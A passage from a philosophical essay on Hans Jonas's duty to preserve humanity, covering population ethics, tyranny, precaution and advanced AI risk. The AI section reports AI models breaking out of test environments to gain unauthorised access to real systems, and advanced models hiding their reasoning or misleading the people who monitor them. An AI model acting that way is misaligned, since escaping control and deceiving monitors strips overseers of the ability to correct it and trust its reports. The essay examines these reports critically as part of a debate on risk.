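- Both people exist and score 5.

If adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, the third possibility is not better than the first. But it is better than the second, because it contains more well-being, shared equally between the two people. So the second cannot be better than the first, or the third would be too. Yet the only differences between the first and the second are that the first person is better off, which is good, and that another person exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Mogensen concludes that the existence of future people could similarly cancel whatever other value humanity's survival has, even if all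 their lives were well worth living. Frick can avoid this by denying that there is one fixed ranking of outcomes, but then he can say only that people have reason to choose survival, not that it would make the world better.

Human extinction would also affect other animals. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism because it implies that we should welcome a weapon that instantly and painlessly killed every human being. Mogensen replies that such a weapon would leave other animals suffering. It would prevent a great deal of suffering by ending factory farming, since American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007 alone. But wild animals would still face hunger, disease and predators, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Anyone who wants humanity to end because of suffering therefore has to show that people will cause more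 suffering in the long run than they prevent.

### What Jonas can reply, and at what cost

Suppose that everyone born from now on will have a painful, permanently incurable disease from the age of ten until they die at about fifty. They can think, keep promises and look after one another, but nearly all of them wish they had never been born. Jonas's position implies that people must continue to have children.

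Jonas could reach a different conclusion if the pain were severe enough to make thought impossible. He did not object to the slogan "first food, then morality", which he took to mean that starving or drowning people cannot yet act morally, so others have a duty to free them from that condition. A population that could think of nothing but its pain would lack the capacity for responsibility, so it would not fulfil the duty of essence. But the people with the disease can still take responsibility, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

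Jonas also held that a person in despair may end her own life, although humanity may never end itself. This makes his view less cruel, but it creates a conflict when nearly everyone is in despair. If they all exercised this right without having children, they would together end humanity, which he forbade. The last people able to have children would therefore have to stay alive and have them, even if they had as much reason for despair as those who had already died.

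Mogensen describes a ranking that Jonas could use to defend his claim. Each life gets one score for higher goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, and another for ordinary pleasure and pain. The future with the larger total for higher goods ranks higher, and the second total only breaks ties. Jonas could count responsibility as a higher good. Ten million sick people might each score 1 for responsibility and −50 for pleasure and pain, which gives totals of 10 million and −500 million. An empty world has totals of 0 and 0. The future with people ranks higher because its first total is larger, and it would still rank higher if the pain were a thousand times worse.

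This shows that Jonas's position is coherent, but not that it is right. Mogensen's scores for higher goods can also be negative. If lifelong agony or slavery lowers that score, a future with enough of it could rank below an empty world. To avoid this conclusion, Jonas would have to say that no suffering is as important as responsibility. The existence of one responsible person would then justify any amount of pain in everyone else.

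A more persuasive reply is that nobody can know that misery will be permanent. Living people can look for a way to end it, and extinction would stop that search. Parfit thought that our descendants might make the future very good, though, as Mogensen notes, "might" is much weaker than "will". But this reply relies on the chance that lives will improve, so anyone who gives it accepts that the balance of happiness and suffering matters. To use it, Jonas would have to give up his claim about a *permanent* preponderance of unhappiness. He would lose little in practice, because no government will ever have proof that misery is permanent.

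### Tyranny "if necessary"

*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) examines Jonas's most controversial remarks about autocracy and deception. Jonas wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and of finding a solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He thought such deception might make people enthusiastic about having less, and compared it to Plato's noble lie, a myth rulers tell citizens for the good of the city.

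Critics accuse Jonas of defending authoritarian government. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* goes furthest, arguing that his attempt at an ethics of responsibility is inseparable from political paternalism and ends in a defence of total government control. Dinneen discusses Kerry Whiteside's complaint that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state, and replies that Jonas also considered how actual communist states had behaved.

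Dinneen connects the remarks about tyranny with Jonas's *heuristics of fear*, the method of imagining what might be lost in order to learn what must be protected. On this reading, Jonas described a future tyranny to frighten people into consuming less while they could still choose to, not to propose it as a political programme. Dinneen points out that Jonas also hoped people might not need a lie, because "the grim truth can also inspire".

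This explains why Jonas dwelt on a form of government he did not want, but it does not fully answer the charge. A doctor who warns a patient that he will lose his leg if he keeps smoking does not want to amputate it, but she thinks amputation might become the right treatment. Similarly, Jonas could hope that tyranny would never be necessary and still believe that it would be justified if it were.

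Jonas's ethics need not lead to total control, however, because the duty to ensure that humanity exists does not settle who should govern. Tiarsmith concludes that both democracies and autocracies could fulfil it, so people have to choose between them on other grounds. For most people, those grounds include the right to criticise their government and vote it out. The duty does not require them to give up these rights unless there is no other way to save humanity, and Jonas never showed that democracies could not save it.

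### A thousand innocent people

In *Mortality and Morality* (1996), a collection of his late essays, Jonas asked whether people may be inhumane so that human beings can continue to live on Earth. According to Tiarsmith, Jonas did not really try to answer the question there, although he seems to have suggested in an interview that people might have to accept oppression in a desperate situation.

Tiarsmith shows that the duty does little to protect living individuals. Suppose one country's pollution threatens humanity's existence. Its neighbours could try to stop the pollution through diplomacy, through trade sanctions or by killing the country's entire population. Any of these might save humanity, so the duty does not rule out the massacre. Nor does it forbid rich countries to let the Marshall Islands disappear under the rising sea, because humanity could continue without them. In both cases,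 the objection comes from the rights of the people who live there.

Tiarsmith answers that people may do what would otherwise be wrong only if there is no other way to ensure that humanity continues. This rules out the massacre as long as sanctions would work. But if nothing else would work, he sets no limit on what people may do.

Suppose a virus has infected everyone on Earth and will kill them all within a year. Doctors can make a cure only from rare cells that a thousand people carry. Taking enough cells would kill those people, and all of them refuse. The doctors are certain that the cure would work and that there is no alternative.

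In this case, the lives of eight billion people are at stake as well as humanity's existence. To test the duty of existence by itself, suppose that the virus makes everyone infertile but does no other harm. If the doctors do nothing, everyone now alive, including the thousand, can live to a comfortable old age, and then humanity will end. If the doctors kill the thousand, they do so to ensure that there will be people in the future, not to save anyone's life.

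Someone who thinks the duty is absolute must tell the doctors to kill the thousand in both cases. If ten thousand people are enough to continue the species, and the doctors can cure them only by killing everybody else, she must also tell them to kill more than 7.99 billion people. This would fulfil the duty of existence just as fully as saving everyone would, because the duty sets no target for population size.

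Some of what Jonas wrote supports this view. He said that people's duties to those they bring into existence are subordinate to the duty to ensure that there are people at all, and that humanity's capacity for truth, judgment and freedom must be preserved "at any price". But he was discussing giving up risky technological improvements, not killing innocent people. And even if other duties derive from the duty to ensure that humanity exists, it does not follow that this duty always outweighs them. Many of a hospital's rules exist to help cure patients, but its doctors may not kill one patient to cure five others.

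Tiarsmith tries to derive the permission from morality itself, arguing that every valid moral principle must require people to preserve the conditions for following it. Even if this is true, a principle against killing the innocent could require people to preserve humanity only in ways that do not kill innocent people. He also denies that his imperative is the supreme moral principle, but it is supreme in the cases where it matters most if it overrides every other principle whenever nothing else will save humanity.

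Someone who thinks that rights limit the duty will forbid the killing in both cases. On this view, people have a duty to pursue an end, but only in ways that respect the rights of others. The doctors may explain what is at stake and ask for volunteers. Jonas praised people who give their lives for others or for humanity, and called their sacrifice a choice in favour of existence. Perhaps some of the thousand even ought to volunteer, but it does not follow that anyone may force them. Jonas allowed political leaders to stake their nation's existence in an extreme emergency, partly because a leader acting as the people's trustee may presume their agreement, but the doctors cannot presume the agreement of people who have refused.

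This view protects the thousand completely, but they could then end humanity by refusing. Many people who accept this when the virus only causes infertility will find it much harder to accept when eight billion people would die. The thousand would die within a year anyway, so the doctors would be taking a few months of life from each of them.

On a threshold view, which lies between the other two, people must normally respect rights, even when violating them would do somewhat more good, but may violate them to prevent a great enough catastrophe. Robert Nozick, a leading defender of strict rights, left open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

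With the deadly virus, the doctors would save about eight million people for each person they killed, and most supporters of a threshold would probably allow this. With the virus that causes infertility, the doctors would save no one's life, so whether they may kill someone depends on how much humanity's continuation matters apart from the lives of people now alive. Those who think that it has enormous final value may still permit the killing, but those who think that it has only modest value will not.

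| | Kill 1,000 to stop the deadly virus | Kill 1,000 to prevent universal infertility | Kill all but 10,000 to prevent universal infertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute duty** | Doctors must | Doctors must | Doctors must |
| **Duty limited by rights** | Doctors must not | Doctors must not | Doctors must not |
| **Threshold view** | Probably permissible | Depends on the value of humanity's continuation | Almost certainly wrong |

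People often use thresholds without knowing exactly where they lie. A parent can know that a severed finger is a reason to call an ambulance and a scratch isn't, without knowing exactly how deep a cut has to be. This is a reply to the usual objection that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, since if killing a thousand people is permissible, killing 1,001 probably is too, and nobody can say where this stops.

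The threshold view is the most plausible of the three. It explains why the doctors may act against the deadly virus, and why they may not kill almost everyone alive so that a few can have descendants. But it does not settle the middle case, which tests Jonas's duty most directly. Since the living would lose no years of life if the doctors did nothing, the argument for killing the thousand would have to rest almost entirely on a duty owed to no one, and killing them would certainly violate their rights.

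Real governments would never have the doctors' certainty. Tiarsmith worries that a tyrant could exploit the uncertainty by claiming that oppression might be the only way to save humanity and that nobody should risk finding out. A government that wanted to override people's rights to save humanity would need to show that it had tried everything else. Its opponents would also need to be free to dispute the evidence, because silencing them would remove the best way to find out whether the sacrifice is necessary.

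### How the duty of essence limits the means

Jonas's own duty of essence gave him a reason to reject some methods of saving humanity, because it forbids preserving the species by permanently destroying its capacity for responsibility.

Suppose a government could prevent a war that would kill everyone only by imposing a genetic change that would leave later people unable to question instructions. Jonas would have to reject the plan, even though the alternative is extinction.

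People living under strict rationing for twenty years might resent it, and their government might treat them unjustly, but they could still judge what it was doing and hold it to account later. Most dictatorships also leave this capacity intact, which is why some of their subjects resist. The duty of essence counts much more heavily against a regime that uses drugs or lifelong indoctrination to ensure that nobody can ever want to resist.

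The noble lie is harder to classify. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, another critic Dinneen cites, calls it self-contradictory because it imposes on people a responsibility that should come from their freedom. A single lie during an emergency would not destroy anyone's capacity for responsibility, and people could discover the truth afterwards. But if every generation had to believe the lie, only the rulers would ever knowingly take responsibility for humanity's future, while everyone else would follow instructions for false reasons.

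The duty of essence, however, does not protect the thousand people with the rare cells. If the doctors killed them, the survivors would still be free and responsible, and might feel guilty for the rest of their lives. As Tiarsmith points out, people have committed many atrocities without making it impossible for later people to act morally. Jonas's duty protects humanity's capacity for responsibility, which can survive the murder of any particular person. He has to appeal to the thousand people's own rights to explain why the doctors may not simply take the cells.

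## Whether humanity's existence may be staked on a technology

The doctors who could prevent universal infertility by killing a thousand people knew what would happen whether or not they acted. People who develop a new technology rarely know so much. They may expect enormous benefits but also see a small chance that it will end humanity. Jonas discussed such gambles in the second chapter of his 1979 book, before he tried to prove that humanity ought to exist. He concluded that nobody may risk humanity's existence to improve the human condition, however good the odds.

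### Using fear to find out what matters

Jonas based his heuristics of fear on the idea that people recognise evils more easily than goods, so they can learn what to protect by imagining its loss. A woman who has always been healthy may not think about her health until a doctor finds a lump. Moral rules can arise in a similar way. Jonas remarked in his 1972 lecture that there is a commandment against killing because people kill.

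But the dangers that worried Jonas had not happened yet, and most of them threatened people not yet born. In the lecture he admitted that fear protects people well enough against dangers they may live to see, but not against distant ones, which tend to start with something small and innocent. Only "awe of the sacred with its unqualified veto" seemed to him strong enough for those, and he thought religion could no longer supply it.

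In 1979 Jonas therefore argued that people have a duty to fear. They must work out the remote effects of what they are doing and let those effects move them, even though strangers will suffer them. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* interprets such a call for fear as a demand for imaginative reflection. This helps answer the objection that nobody can feel afraid on command, since an engineer who isn't worried about a pesticide can still imagine a town where the last school has closed.

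Fear is a poor guide to probability. Many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving kills far more people per kilometre. Fear also doesn't show that the thing at risk deserves protection, since a slave owner may dread the abolition of slavery. Jonas accepted that his method was only a start and philosophers would still have to establish what is good.

### Why the worse forecast comes first

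Jonas's 1979 book opens with the thesis that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat or become inseparable from one (excerpted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018*, 2018). Experts will therefore often disagree about whether a technology will do more good than harm. In a section called "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", Jonas argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should act on the worse forecast.

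One of Jonas's reasons came from a comparison with evolution. Evolution proceeds by small changes, and most of its mistakes kill a single organism without harming the species. Technology changes the whole world in a few large steps, so people have fewer chances to correct a mistake. Technologies also gather momentum. A city can decide whether to build its first motorway, but the next one is hard to refuse once half the city's people live in suburbs they can leave only by car. Finally, Jonas thought that evolution has already produced something of immense value, beings capable of truth and responsibility, and that a possible improvement does not justify endangering them.

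The first two reasons support going slowly and keeping decisions reversible. Neither shows that gloomy forecasts are more likely to be true, and some have been badly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. Jonas replied to such criticism that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so mocking them when things turn out well is unfair. This defence fits the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, because governments listened and phased out the gases destroying it. It is less convincing for Ehrlich, who had dismissed the hope that new crops would feed everyone in time.

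### What people may bet, and for what

Jonas recognised that nearly everything people do is partly a gamble with what belongs to others. Someone who drives to work puts pedestrians at some risk and cannot ask each one for permission. Nobody could live by a rule against all such risks, so Jonas asked how much people may stake and for what purpose.

Jonas allowed political leaders to risk their nation's entire existence to avert a supreme evil, such as conquest by an enemy who would enslave everyone, but not to make a tolerable life magnificent. He reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

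The rule is stricter when humanity itself is at stake. As quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, it is that neither the existence nor the essence of man as a whole may ever be "made a stake in the hazards of action". It therefore also covers a technology that might leave people alive but incapable of responsibility.

Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence depends on the kind of duty he was defending. A mountaineer may attempt a climb that could kill her, because the life she risks is her own. But the duty to ensure that humanity exists is owed to no one, so the living cannot waive it, even unanimously.

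This shows that consent cannot justify the gamble, but not yet that all risk is forbidden. A museum's trustees cannot waive their duty to preserve a painting, but they may lend it to a museum in another city, even though the plane carrying it might crash. Parents cannot waive their duty to keep their baby alive, but they may still drive her to the seaside.

Jonas therefore needed a further premise, which he drew from his view that existence and nothingness do not differ merely by degree. He thought that if no finite gain can make up for the loss of humanity, none can make up for the chance of losing it. He compared his rule with Descartes's method of doubt, which treats whatever is doubtful as if it were false. Jonas's rule is to treat a doubtful catastrophe as if it were certain, provided it is severe enough.

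Taken literally, this premise demands too much. If no other good can outweigh any chance of extinction, then a government ought to close its hospitals and spend the money on telescopes that would make an asteroid strike very slightly less likely, which hardly anyone believes. A more reasonable reading is that people may not create a *realistic* possibility of extinction for the sake of other benefits. This version is still very strict, but someone has to judge which possibilities are realistic.

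### A chance of one in a thousand

Suppose a new technology would cure diseases that will otherwise kill 20 million of the world's 8 billion people, but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone.

*Expected deaths* are the number of people who might die multiplied by the chance that they will. The technology causes 8 million expected deaths (8 billion people times a 1 in 1,000 chance) and prevents about 20 million. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive should therefore build it.

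Everyone might also consent. If nobody knows who will fall ill, each person has a 1 in 400 chance of being among the 20 million. With the technology, each person's chance of an early death falls to 1 in 1,000, so everyone has good reason to vote for it.

Jonas would forbid a technology that cures diseases but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving nobody alive, even if everyone voted for it. A second technology might cure the same diseases but be certain to kill 8 million people, chosen at random. The expected deaths are the same, and everyone has the same reason to agree to it. There may be other objections to the second technology, but Jonas's rule on wagers does not apply to it, because humanity would continue.

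Someone who counts future lives might also reject the first technology. If humanity would otherwise have 10 trillion more members, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, far more than the 20 million the technology saves. But she would accept it if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, because the expected loss would then be only about 10,000 lives. Jonas's rule, read literally, would forbid the technology even at those odds.

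Now suppose that humanity also faces a 3 in 1,000 chance of extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered virus, and that the technology would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. The technology still carries its own 1 in 1,000 risk, so building it would lower the total risk from 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

The veto cannot settle the choice here. If it forbids every choice that might lead to extinction, it forbids both building the technology and refusing to build it. Jonas could reply that people who build it gamble with humanity, whereas people who refuse merely leave an existing danger alone, but this would be odd for someone who believed in a duty to *ensure* that humanity exists. If people have a duty to deflect an approaching asteroid, they cannot ignore a virus just because they did not make it.

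Jonas's exception for a supreme evil favours building the technology. Although he introduced it for leaders whose nations were in danger, the same reasoning seems to apply here, since people would be taking a smaller chance of extinction to escape a larger one. But the decision would then depend on the size of each risk, and Jonas wanted a rule that people could follow without knowing such figures. If the technology reduced the other risk only from 3 to 2.5 in 1,000, for example, building it would raise the total risk to 3.5 in 1,000.

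People might also have a third option, which is to wait for ten years of research before using the technology. Suppose the virus's 3 in 1,000 risk is spread evenly over a century, and the research would reduce the technology's own risk to 1 in 10,000. People would face the full risk from the virus for the first ten years (0.3 in 1,000). They would then face the technology's smaller risk (0.1 in 1,000) and a third of the original risk from the virus for the remaining ninety years (0.9 in 1,000).

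| | Total risk of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| **Never build it** | 3 in 1,000 | 24 million |
| **Build it now** | About 2 in 1,000 | About 16 million |
| **Build it after ten years of research** | About 1.3 in 1,000 | About 10 million |

With these figures, waiting is safest. It would be a mistake to veto the technology permanently, or to build it at once just because it is better than nothing.

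### Can any imagined catastrophe block anything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong rules of precaution are paralysing, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. This objection is less damaging to Jonas than to someone who wants to avoid risk in general, because his veto does not apply to a new drug that might kill some patients, or even to a dam that might drown a city. It would forbid every option, and so give no guidance, only if each one might end humanity.

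But almost anything might end humanity if far-fetched scenarios count. A new particle accelerator might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, and cancelling it might prevent the one discovery that would have saved everyone. If both scenarios count, the rule forbids both building the accelerator and cancelling it.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this problem in practice. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck that they had agreed to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. He thought it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. With 2.3 billion people alive, his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war killed. Jonas's rule, read literally,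 would not allow even that much risk. Hans Bethe, who had checked the physics, later insisted that there had never been any such chance, because the calculations had ruled it out.

Bethe's answer could satisfy Jonas because it rules out the catastrophe rather than weighing its risk against the benefits of winning the war. It also suggests how to handle far-fetched warnings. People who warn of a catastrophe should be able to describe how it could happen without contradicting well-established science, and those who want to go ahead should then have to show that it cannot happen or that its probability is negligible. This makes the rule usable, though people will still disagree about what counts as negligible.

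Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who developed Jonas's ideas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying"), argued that people often know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it. He thought the critics, who worry that people will believe in too many disasters, had the wrong problem in mind. He took an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible, but that it quickly came to seem normal once it broke out.

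Dupuy therefore proposed that people should think of the catastrophe as their fate, as certain and not merely possible, and then do everything they can to prevent it. This seems self-defeating, because if they succeed, the prophecy was false. The biblical prophet Jonah faced this problem when he foretold that Nineveh would be destroyed, and God spared its people because they repented. Dupuy's answer draws on nuclear deterrence, where fear of a war that seems inevitable may be what keeps the peace. He thinks people have to keep the disaster in mind even while they are avoiding it.

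This is a good defence of Jonas's demand that people imagine the worst. A government that treats a pandemic as certain will probably stock more masks than one that assigns it a probability of 2 per cent a year. But Dupuy's method does not help when people can imagine one catastrophe if they build a technology and another if they do not, because treating both as fate gives them no reason to choose either option.

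Restraint can also do harm short of extinction. If people delay the technology in the first example, some patients will die of diseases it would have cured. Jonas could rightly reply that humanity can recover from a delay, but these patients cannot. His rule requires them to give up a real chance of living for the sake of a duty owed to no one. A government that applied the rule would at least have to look for safer ways to save them.

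### Did Jonas invent the precautionary principle?

The best-known form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment because they lack full scientific certainty.

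According to Dinneen, it is generally accepted that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for this principle, although Jonas never mentioned it by name. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, is more cautious, noting that Jonas used *Vorsicht*, an ordinary word for caution, rather than the German legal term *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The dates also count against Jonas having originated the principle, because West German officials were applying it to air pollution in the early 1970s, several years before his book appeared. His influence is easier to document among philosophers and lawyers who later tried to justify the principle, especially in France, where François Ewald and Dupuy discussed him.

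According to Bertrand Guillaume, supporters of the precautionary principle expect science to reduce the uncertainty, so they treat their measures as provisional. Jonas thought that some of the uncertainty would never go away. The precautionary principle also allows governments to weigh costs, whereas Jonas considered protecting humanity an absolute obligation. For Jonas, the mere possibility of the worst outcome can be decisive, even if it is improbable.

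Bertrand Guillaume concludes that the precautionary principle is too weak for the dangers people now face. It is weaker than Jonas's rule, but in the example of the virus that is an advantage. A government that treats its restrictions as provisional can delay the technology for ten years and then allow it, whereas one that follows an absolute veto would never have a reason to lift the veto, even if the virus became more dangerous. Dupuy instead criticised the precautionary principle for presenting the problem as a lack of knowledge. If people already know about a danger but do not believe in it, more research will not make them act.

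### Advanced AI

Since 2023, philosophers have applied Jonas's rule to artificial intelligence. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, uses the heuristics of fear to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks that building a superhuman AI under present conditions will most likely kill everyone on Earth. The worry concerns *alignment*, or making an AI system pursue what its makers want. In Henriques's illustration, a machine built to make toothpicks destroys every tree on Earth to get the wood. Yudkowsky argues that such a system would be dangerous if it were much more capable than people and indifferent to them, even if it were not conscious. He adds that if people fail at alignment the first time, they will not be alive to learn from the mistake.

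Henriques argues that the dispute over whether to restrain technology is less balanced than it looks, and that developers should hold back until there is enough evidence to dismiss the forecasts of disaster. Jonas's reasoning supports the first claim. If the cautious side is wrong, people get the benefits years late, whereas the opposite mistake would end humanity. But this holds only if AI would not have protected humanity from some other danger during the delay.

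Estimates of the danger vary widely. Henriques cites a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median 10 per cent chance that people will fail to control future AI systems, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a larger survey the next year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers and got median answers of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. A forecasting tournament that ended in 2022 asked only about extinction by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 per cent. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

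Even the lowest of these figures is almost four times the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. But nobody can check them against a record of past cases, as an insurer can check an estimate of fire risk. The surveys also combine extinction with a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive, though it would threaten what Jonas called the human essence. Both the surveys and the tournament predate the AI systems that companies were testing in 2026. The figures are good evidence that many informed people take the possibility seriously, but they don't reliably measure how likely it is.

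Critics reply that this possibility gets too much attention. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and machines often described as if they were human rivals. In one paper, for example, AI systems develop motives once they become aware of their own mortality. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue that such scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, and that discussing them distracts from present harms and the power of large technology companies. They would rather start from how people build, own and use AI now.

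The review by Bareis and colleagues is a good reason to distrust some of the scenarios, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, partly because they searched for papers in September 2024. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Nobody's survival was at stake, but these incidents show that developers can lose control of a system. A lack of proof also does not settle the matter for Jonas, who meant his rule for dangers that people cannot prove in advance. Bareis and colleagues are right that attention is limited, but some measures, such as independent inspection of AI companies, would help to expose both present harms and warning signs of greater ones.

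### What the rule forbids AI companies to do

If building an AI system has a realistic chance of ending humanity, Jonas's rule forbids a company to build it for profit, for scientific glory, to make everyone rich or even to cure cancer, because none of these aims, however good, would save humanity from extinction. The rule applies whether or not customers want the system, and whether the chance is 10 per cent or 0.38 per cent.

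Some people inside the industry describe the situation in similar terms. Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives, according to Fortune. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report from November, describes a debate inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

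These employees know more about the models than outsiders do, but their fears do not establish a probability of extinction. A model can be too dangerous to release without threatening humanity as a whole, for example because criminals would use it to break into banks. Jonas's method gives the employees' warnings extra weight, but his veto applies only if the danger extends to all of humanity.

The best defence for companies under Jonas's rule is that building AI might make extinction less likely, for example by protecting people against engineered viruses. This could be true, but as in the earlier example, it depends on how much danger the technology removes, how much it adds and whether people could make it safer by waiting. A company that relies on this defence also has to explain why it needs a general and very powerful system if a narrower one could design vaccines.

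The other version concerns competitors. A researcher quoted in an earlier Fortune (2026) article said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Suppose a careful company thinks its rival's system would have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that it could reduce this to 3 per cent by building its own system first. If the rival will build its system in any case, the careful company lowers the risk by competing. But the rival may believe the same about itself, and they can't both be the safer one. If each hurries because of the other, the danger may rise above 5 per cent, whereas they would remove this particular danger if both stopped.

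A company acting alone may truthfully say that it cannot prevent the gamble, but governments and companies acting together might be able to. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy for this kind of reason. Zehnder (2026) reports in *#Verantwortungslücke 6* that in September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and a temporary moratorium on training the next generation of models, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Leaders who support a joint halt have less excuse for saying that one is impossible, though they still have to persuade other companies and countries to join.

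A halt could also be dangerous, depending on how people enforced it. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break it. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that threatened humanity too. Jonas's rule therefore gives people a strong reason to seek an agreement and verify that others keep it, but it does not automatically justify every means of stopping AI.

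| Reason for building a dangerous AI system | What Jonas's rule implies | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit, knowledge or prosperity** | Forbidden if extinction is a realistic possibility | Whether it is realistic |
| **Curing diseases that do not threaten humanity** | Forbidden on the same condition | Whether it is realistic, and whether safer systems could find the cures |
| **Preventing extinction from another cause** | Permissible at most if it lowers the total risk | The size of both risks, and what waiting would achieve |
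| **Getting ahead of a less careful rival** | Permissible at most if no joint halt is possible | Who is safer, and whether rivals would stop |

The companies' own decisions show how much the burden of proof matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's reason was closer to Jonas's, since it acted on an unconfirmed danger. Anthropic's reason could also satisfy him if the safeguards reliably removed any realistic chance of catastrophe, but not if they only made the benefits worth the risk.

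Keeping a dangerous model inside the company would not necessarily satisfy Jonas either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If a model could escape from its developers, the gamble begins before any customer uses it. Tests may not settle whether it could. Bethe did not have to worry about being misled by the nitrogen he studied when he checked whether the atmosphere would ignite, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading account of it.

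## Whether artificial successors could take humanity's place

Suppose everyone joins the pact to have no children, but the last generation builds machines to carry on after it. The machines talk, study the stars, keep their promises and look after the whales. The last people die of old age, pleased with what they leave behind. Whether anyone has broken Jonas's duty depends on what the duty protects.

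### Two readings of what must survive

Jonas's writings support two answers. On the *human reading*, the duty protects living, mortal human beings, and nothing else can take their place. On the *responsibility reading*, it protects the existence of beings who can bear responsibility, and human beings matter because they are the only such beings known.

The responsibility reading fits Jonas's argument better. He called the possibility of responsibility the first object of all responsibility, and he claimed only that humans are the one kind of being *known to us* that can bear responsibility. If a machine could bear it too, his argument would support the machine's existence as much as ours.

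The human reading fits many passages that de Oliveira collects. In *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* (1985), Jonas wrote that modern biology forces people to ask why "man, as evolution has produced him, should remain preserved". He described people as nature's children, who owe loyalty to all of nature's creations, not only to themselves. He also rejected the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's hope that true humanity still lay in the future. In Jonas's view, "genuine man is always already there", in his greatness and his wretchedness, so nobody needs to produce a better version.

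But Jonas wrote these passages against people who wanted to redesign human beings, and he didn't consider machines that could bear responsibility. He shows his attachment to humanity as it is, but doesn't explain why a different being with the same capacity for responsibility would be worth less.

On both readings, the duty forbids extinction without successors and replacement by machines that cannot bear responsibility, however clever the machines are. The readings differ only if the machines can bear responsibility. In that case, the last generation has broken the duty on the human reading but fulfilled it on the responsibility reading.

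Even then, the responsibility reading gives nobody a reason to replace people. Jonas's duty sets no target for how many responsible beings there should be or how well they should live, so humanity already satisfies it. And killing people to make room for machines would violate their rights on either reading.

### Torpedoes and hungry animals

Jonas argued that machines could never have purposes of their own. A clock has only the purpose its maker gave it, but a clock also does nothing to reach a goal. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, detects a ship and corrects its course whenever the ship turns. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that such a machine behaves purposefully, much as a cat does when it chases a mouse. Both use *feedback*, meaning they keep adjusting their movements to reduce the distance to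 the target. Wiener later named the study of such systems *cybernetics*.

Jonas replied in "Cybernetics and Purpose", an essay in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), by distinguishing *serving* a purpose from *having* one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it but has none of its own. Feedback explains how it stays on course, but not why hitting the ship should count as success rather than as just one of the ways its journey can end.

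Animals also sense and move, but Jonas thought the cyberneticists had left out the wanting that connects the two. A fox runs after a hare because it is hungry, and it gets hungry because it must keep replacing its own matter to stay alive. A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism must keep replacing its matter to exist. Jonas concluded that only living things have needs, and therefore that only they have purposes of their own.

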